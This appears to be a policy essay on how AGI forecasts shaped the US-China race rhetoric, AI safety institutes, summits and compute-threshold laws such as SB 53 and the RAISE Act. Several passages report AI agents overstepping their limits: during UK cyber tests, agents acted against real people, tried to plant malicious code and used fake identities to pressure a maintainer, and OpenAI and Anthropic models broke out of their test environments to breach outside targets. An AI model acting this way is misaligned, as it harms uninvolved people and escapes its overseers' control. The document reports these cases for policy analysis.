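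Two months later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan shows that the language of racing had become official policy, though a government can want to win a contest over chips, exports and weapons without expecting AGI by any particular date.

It is much harder to show that the essay or the scenario caused either government document. Goldman credits Aschenbrenner with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C.", while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that his essay has "reportedly" been influential in policy circles. The order of events is consistent with his influence, but a commission that exists to study competition with China could have reached its recommendation without him, and OpenAI and Anthropic were making similar arguments at the time. Vance's interview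 is firmer evidence because he named what he had read, but it does not show that he would have supported a different policy otherwise.

### Slowing the rival and freeing the home side

A country that believes it is in a race can improve its position by slowing its competitor down or by avoiding rules that slow its own companies, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain.

The value of export controls on AI chips depends heavily on timelines. If controls set China back by three years, they could decide a contest that ends in three years. In a contest that lasts 20 years, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls would give it a strong reason to do so.

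Short timelines cannot fully explain the export controls, though. The United States introduced its first broad restrictions on AI chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and well before *Situational Awareness*. It later loosened them repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that was sure AGI would arrive in three years and decide the balance of power would probably not sell its rival the chips to build it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

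Companies have used the race to argue against regulation at home. OpenAI, for instance, said restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. In August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The Trump administration, which promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers", has made the same argument.

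These statements are poor evidence of what the companies expect, because the companies would benefit from free training data and lighter rules even if AGI were 50 years away. Rendall and colleagues compare the statements to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The argument could still influence a legislator who believes it, whether or not the lobbyist does. It has not always succeeded, since the European Union and several American states have passed laws on advanced AI.

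### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner makes his fullest case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He argues that a country two years behind on superintelligence might be as helpless as Iraq was, and that even nuclear weapons might not protect it. If the leading country were a dictatorship, it could use the same technology to make its rule permanent.

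He also thinks China could catch up. He estimated that the chips it could make in 2024 were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought it could easily steal American algorithms.

Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure its AI was under control, while a two-month lead would not. He does not expect a treaty to provide that time, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is further ahead takes fewer risks, which supports his view that a lead helps safety.

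Proponents of racing can also argue that slower development might not make AI much safer. Researchers may need to study very capable models, or even use them for some of the alignment work, so a pause in building them would hold back safety research too. AGI could also cure diseases and raise living standards, and every year of delay postpones those benefits.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of this at first, including the premise that AGI would give its owner decisive power, and argue that racing is still against a country's own interests. Besides losing control of a misaligned system, they list several other possible catastrophes:

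- Someone could use a well-aligned AGI to seize power.
- A rival could start a war to prevent the leader from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruption could wear down society until it collapsed.
- People could gradually hand over control to machines that did what each of them asked.

These dangers depend on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the others. If five such dangers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 23 per cent.

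A supporter of racing could reply that most of these dangers would remain if China built AGI first, which is the logic of Tan's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing still adds a good deal to them, because a country in a hurry gives up safety for speed and leaves everyone less time to adapt.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether the winner could dominate the loser. They note that espionage might make any lead short-lived, and that some analysts expect nuclear deterrents to survive even superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's own concern about theft adds to the problem for his argument, because as long as China can copy American algorithms, faster American progress also speeds up China and does little to widen the gap. He accepts this, which is why he wants the laboratories to improve their security very soon.

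The disagreement is mainly about how China will respond. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor public statements that suggest such a goal, and they worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing once it saw soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar computing clusters, and he thought the United States should plan for that. But by his account American construction would alert China, so by racing, the United States would help create the rival that is its reason to race.

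Even a large lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They also point out that the plan requires China to stand by while the United States acquires decisive power over it. They prefer cooperation, although they concede that a limit on AI development would be hard to verify and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which would be useful whoever builds superintelligence first.

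Aschenbrenner's case for racing is strongest if China will race whatever the United States does and if American leaders would slow down once ahead. Little evidence supports either assumption. The case against racing is also incomplete, because China's public restraint in 2026 does not guarantee restraint when AGI looks months away.

### Whether short forecasts speed up the race

Forecasting that advanced AI will arrive soon might make people more cautious, or it might make them hurry. The investment fund is solid evidence that such a forecast can attract money. Vance's answer about a pause suggests that it can also fail to make a worried politician more willing to stop. Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, amid calls for a slowdown.

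Forecasts of short timelines have also led to proposals for restraint. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a plan that Rendall and colleagues list among calls for international limits on advanced AI. The people who demanded a slowdown that September were also worried about what AI might soon do. But proposals are weaker evidence than spending, because people can make them without giving anything up.

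The advice that accompanies an AGI forecast probably matters as much as the predicted date. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both took AGI by 2027 seriously, but Aschenbrenner told the United States to win the race, while Kokotajlo described how a race could kill everyone. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations changed with how much time they thought they had, but a shorter deadline can make either a crash programme or an emergency treaty look more urgent. A better test would give officials the same early date and vary only what they heard about how close their rival was. If the race models are right, officials who thought the rival was far behind would be more willing to slow down.

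## AI safety institutes and international summits

Until 2023, officials deciding how quickly to respond to AI relied mostly on the companies that built the newest models to tell them what those models could do. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside those companies, and nobody outside could verify the results.

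An AI safety institute is a government body that runs its own tests on advanced models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first one in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries.

### Testing without the power to refuse

A company agrees to give an AI safety institute access to a model some days or weeks before releasing it. The institute's staff ask the model technical questions, set it long tasks to carry out on its own, and try to get round the safeguards that should stop it from helping criminals. They tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to fix and when to release the model. The institute usually cannot stop the release, whereas a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe.

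The UK government chose four subjects for its institute's first tests:

- whether a model could help someone to carry out a cyberattack, acquire a weapon or spread disinformation
- how it might affect society, for example through biased answers or loss of privacy
- how easily someone could break its safeguards
- whether it could escape human control by deceiving its operators, copying itself or adapting to their attempts to intervene

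The government hoped the results would act as an early warning. But it ruled out declaring any model safe and accepted that tests might miss some of what a model can do. It saw itself as having one clear advantage over private testers, in tests related to national security, which require very sensitive knowledge.

The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presents AI safety institutes as a response to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Testing is a fairly cheap way to find out sooner. Because hiring a team takes time, even a small chance of dangerous AI within a few years can justify starting early.

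### From a taskforce to Bletchley Park

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million. In June, the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it, two months after he published the essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the science department kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services.

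At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before their release. The agreement was not legally binding, but it is the basis of the British AI Safety Institute's access to models.

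The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute's first year, less than a tenth of the British taskforce's initial funding.

### What ministers said they were worried about

British ministers gave several reasons for acting, and only some concerned future AI. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, opened the institute's founding paper by calling ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", because such rapid progress had surprised people. The paper also listed harms already happening, such as chatbots that encouraged harmful actions or gave biased advice. National prestige was another reason. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* stated that the aim was to "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety".

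The founding paper mentioned that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, but it gave no date. Before the summit, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. In one, a system was so general that nobody could test it in all its uses, and in another, AI had disappointed. The office found too little evidence to rule out that future systems could threaten humanity's existence. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, mentioned superintelligence in a speech a week before the summit, but told people not to lose sleep over it yet.

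These statements suggest that officials were preparing for a wide range of timelines and had not settled on a short one. The AI Safety Institute's original mission, according to its *About us* page, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances", which is a sensible aim for a government that doesn't trust any particular forecast.

American leaders put more weight on present harms. In London, where she announced the US institute, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly person to lose a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

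ChatGPT probably explains why Britain acted in 2023 rather than several years later, so the timing is largely a capability effect. But it explains the choice of tests poorly. The UK government wanted to test whether a model could escape its operators and survive on its own, which no model of 2023 could plausibly have done. It also wanted to track whether AI could help to build more powerful AI, which it thought might lead to rapid advances. A government concerned only with the chatbots of the day would have had little reason to look for either ability, so the choice of tests is better evidence of a belief effect.

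### The summits and their promises

| Summit | Date | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of advanced AI; voluntary testing before release |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Safety commitments from 16 companies; agreement to link national institutes |
| Paris | February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without American or British support |
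| New Delhi | February 2026 | Company commitments on usage data and tests in more languages |

The Seoul summit produced the most demanding promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company would choose its own threshold and judge for itself whether its models had crossed it, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

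Also at Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, which led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and began working on shared testing methods. Without shared methods, governments may disagree about how dangerous a model is only because their institutes tested it differently.

The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. Britain commissioned it from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and asked for a summary of existing research without policy recommendations, so that countries with different policies could accept it. Experts nominated by the participating governments advise its writers.

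The International AI Safety Report has not endorsed any one timeline. Its first full edition, in January 2025, treated slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all possible in the coming years. It described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, whose measures may prove unnecessary if they act before the evidence is clear but may come too late if they wait. OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model after the report had been drafted, so Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note about them. Shorter updates between editions began in October 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report.

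### Money, staff and an accidental attack

By the end of 2025, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting skilled people despite paying less than industry. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect.

In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a figure of £500 million, but that also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

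In late July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents cyber-security challenges to solve, with access to the live internet and the usual safeguards switched off. In ten of the 122 attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The staff counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. These efforts failed, and the institute knew of no harm outside the test, according to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes.

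A regulator that only checked a company's paperwork would probably not have discovered any of this. But the institute had also failed to contain its own experiment, and the people its agents targeted had not agreed to take part.

### Paris, the new names and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". France used the event to promote investment. About 60 countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

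Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change in Munich and shifted the institute's focus from bias and misinformation to cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons, according to Longterm Wiki. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study the use of AI in crime.

In June 2025, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also assess foreign AI. That September, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The international network also dropped "safety" from its name and is now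 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 focused mainly on economic development and wider access to AI. Companies promised to share statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. These promises are useful but much more modest than the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model. Switzerland has offered to host the next summit in 2027.

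### Whether governments stopped expecting AGI

The British government is unlikely to have made these changes because it no longer expected AGI soon. When Kyle renamed the institute, the Metaculus median for general AI was near its earliest date of the whole period. The median moved later during 2025, so this explanation is more plausible for the New Delhi summit. But Sam Altman told the audience there that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

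Britain dropped bias and misinformation, which are harms that existing AI systems already cause, from its institute's work. The institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping much more powerful AI systems under control. These choices are better evidence of what ministers believed than the institute's name, because loss of control was the obvious subject to drop if they had stopped believing in such systems.

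The American evidence is more mixed. A focus on "demonstrable risks" leaves less room for dangers that nobody has yet observed. But Vance had read *AI 2027* by May 2025, so at least one senior member of the administration knew the case for very short timelines when the institute changed its name.

The other explanation is that governments still expected powerful AI but had come to see it as a matter of security and competition. Britain's objection to the Paris statement supports this, as does the American decision to assess Chinese models. In 2026, the US government became much more involved in deciding who could use new models:

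- In July, it began to dictate which organisations got early access to the latest ones, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it approved releases.
- In August, it completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported.
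- In September, Trump backed self-regulation by the industry, promised to preserve the American lead over China and said he would officially rename AI "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

The American testing body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to describe AI that already exists, so the new name is little evidence of when the administration expects AI to surpass people.

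A government can also worry about security without expecting AGI soon. The American framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, so a government that expected no further progress could still have wanted it. Most American AI policy in 2026 is easier to explain by what AI could already do than by a forecast of AGI.

Ordinary politics also explains part of the change. The Trump administration associated "AI safety" with its predecessor's regulations, and the British government, which wanted American investment, had reason to avoid the phrase. Either government could have renamed its institute without changing its views on AGI.

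### The return of loss of control

In November 2026, the British government put future AI systems at the centre of its policy. The directors of the AI Security Institute had warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Companies already used AI to help build their next models, and the directors thought full self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

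Burnham published the letter and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He wants developers to disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check their work, and people to be able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and asked the institute to propose international standards before the next G20 meeting.

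This is a clearer case of a belief effect than the founding of the institute, because Burnham was responding to advice about how soon a kind of AI that did not yet exist might arrive. Existing capabilities also mattered, since the directors based their warning partly on what companies were already doing with AI. Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack, probably carried out with the help of AI, had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. That attack justifies better cyber defences, but it does not explain a summit agreement on self-improving AI.

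The extra £120 million announced in October is harder to attribute to shorter timelines. Ministers justified it by citing cyber, biological and other threats from AI, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused security incidents during tests. They might well have provided the money without any warning about AI self-improvement.

### Dependence on goodwill

Critics of the British institute usually say that it can test only what companies choose to share. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had still not given the institute models before release. Access later improved, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic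 could withhold new AI models*). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the administration also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access. Britain would need new legislation to compel companies to share their models.

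A government can also put pressure on its own testers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American centre, which is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the voluntary testing framework was still secret a month after it was completed. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether its tests were any good.

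Defenders of the voluntary system can point out that companies gave Britain's AI Security Institute enough access to find dozens of vulnerabilities, and that it started work without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. A legal power might not have helped in September, since OpenAI and Anthropic would still have had to choose between the British government and their own. The institute can also study open-weight models without anyone's permission. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute do more work that does not require early access, such as helping to set requirements for private testing firms and studying ways to verify what AI agents do.

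These are good reasons to keep the institute, but they do not solve the problem of early warning. By testing open models, the institute can learn roughly what the best closed models could do several months earlier, and that delay matters more if progress is speeding up. Even guaranteed access before release may come too late. If the directors are right about self-improvement, a laboratory could use a dangerous model to build its successor before releasing either. An institute would then need access to models while the company was still using them internally. Companies have less commercial reason to allow this, and governments may have to require it by law.

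## Laws written for AI models expected within a few years

An AI safety institute can test whatever model a company gives it, but a law has to state in advance which models it covers and which harms count. Legislators usually decide this by looking at past damage, as with seat-belt laws, which followed decades of crash records. If they want rules in force before a dangerous AI model exists, they have to write the definitions without having seen the model or any harm from it.

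Lawmakers in Washington, California, New York and Brussels based their rules on the amount of computation used to train a model rather than on its capabilities. Developers learn what a model can do only by training and testing it, which is too late for a rule about training, but they have to plan and pay for the computation beforehand.

### Counting the computation

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model in floating-point operations (FLOP):

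training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

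Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the American and Californian threshold of 10^26.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
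|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | no | no |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

GPT-4 may have prompted President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but the order's reporting threshold suggests that officials were planning for models they expected soon. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the most capable model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The threshold was five times higher, so the reporting rule applied to no existing model. If training compute grew fourfold each year, developers would reach the threshold in about 14 months.

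### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better training methods let developers achieve the same performance with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^26 FLOP of training in late 2023 would take 10^25 a little over two years later and about 4 × 10^24 by late 2026. Developers could then train a model with the abilities that worried the order's drafters using less compute than even the European threshold.

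The threshold can also become too broad. As budgets grow, developers will use 10^26 FLOP to train models well behind the best ones, and the law will cover those too.

Developers also now spend much more compute after the initial training run, particularly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The definition of a frontier model in New York's law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), includes compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the initial run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold.

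None of the thresholds counts the compute customers use to run a finished model, although letting a model work longer on a problem often improves the answer. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute.

Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep the definitions current. An early version of a Californian bill, SB 1047, covered models above the 10^26 threshold and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Later amendments dropped the performance test, which would have been hard to apply before training. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and designate individual models below it.

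### Five attempts at a definition

| Text | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, safety tests and security | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Above 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in training costs | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; reasonable care to prevent critical harm; outside audits | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
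| California SB 53, 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final version 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Takes effect January 2027 |
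| EU AI Act, stricter tier for general-purpose models | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, plus models the Commission designates | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

Biden's order was mainly meant to gather information. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from developers. It was aimed at models that might help untrained people make weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A month later, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to outside estimates.

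SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, went much further because it regulated what developers did before training. The bill, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required them to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before they started training it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, lists harms the bill was meant to prevent, including attacks on critical infrastructure, the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and automated crime. The bill's findings referred to threats from "future development" in AI.

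Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model while ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

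Although Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before legislating. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Many of them had lobbied against SB 1047, so he may have had other reasons for the veto that he did not state.

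A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. SB 53's main requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), are that developers publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet.

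Newsom's change of mind can be explained without shorter timelines, because the bill was weaker and he had more evidence. In June 2025, experts he had asked for advice after the veto reported that signs of AI contributing to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their March draft. Still, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The legislature thus accepted part of Newsom's objection but put off addressing it.

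Amendments weakened New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The June version prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the law much closer to California's. The final version also leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

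The remaining provisions are mostly meant to give the government early warning. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The legislature wanted prompt incident reports so that the government could monitor the risks "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Large developers must also assess the dangers of models they use internally and send summaries to the state every three months, which partly addresses the concern that the riskiest models may never be released to the public.

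The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Negotiators added the tier for the most powerful general-purpose models in 2023, after ChatGPT, so the addition was largely a response to what AI could already do. But the Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which was well beyond the abilities of 2023's chatbots.

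None of the five texts gives a date for AGI, and a legislator could support any of them without expecting AGI. But their drafters had to believe that much more dangerous models were likely enough, and close enough, to justify rules for them.

### Europe's first test

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

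OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for more information in October and may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing their replies.

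It is unclear whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already disputed that interpretation in October. The negotiators who wrote the exemption probably did not expect a model to harm outsiders before its developer had released it.

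Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine of 3 per cent of that amount would be about $1 billion. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is less than Anthropic earned every half hour in the third quarter.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but the EU postponed others. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Practical difficulties explain the delay at least as well as beliefs about AGI that might lead the EU to worry more about future models than about present harms such as biased hiring tools. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and those rules affect far more businesses than the handful that train the largest models.

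### Washington against the states

US states have passed the country's main laws on advanced AI, and the federal government has spent much of the past two years trying to override them. A valid federal law takes precedence over a conflicting state law, which is called preemption.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Some opponents had objected to the ban's length. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban was far too blunt because AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill without noticing the ban, turned against the ban because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

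That November, Republicans looked for another way to pass a ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflicted.

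An executive order or a policy statement cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, has objected on those grounds at every step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But federal pressure may weaken or block state laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier models died after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

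Congress has since moved towards combining preemption with federal rules. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on frontier models for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

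Three years is a short term for a federal law, but some forecasts suggest general AI could arrive within that time. A ban on state AI laws starting in mid-2026 would have lasted until mid-2029, and Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by March 2028. A legislator who took that forecast seriously would care much more about the strength of the federal rules than about when the states got their powers back.

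In July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on it and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
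- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also hire a licensed outside organisation for continuous checks on whether it keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

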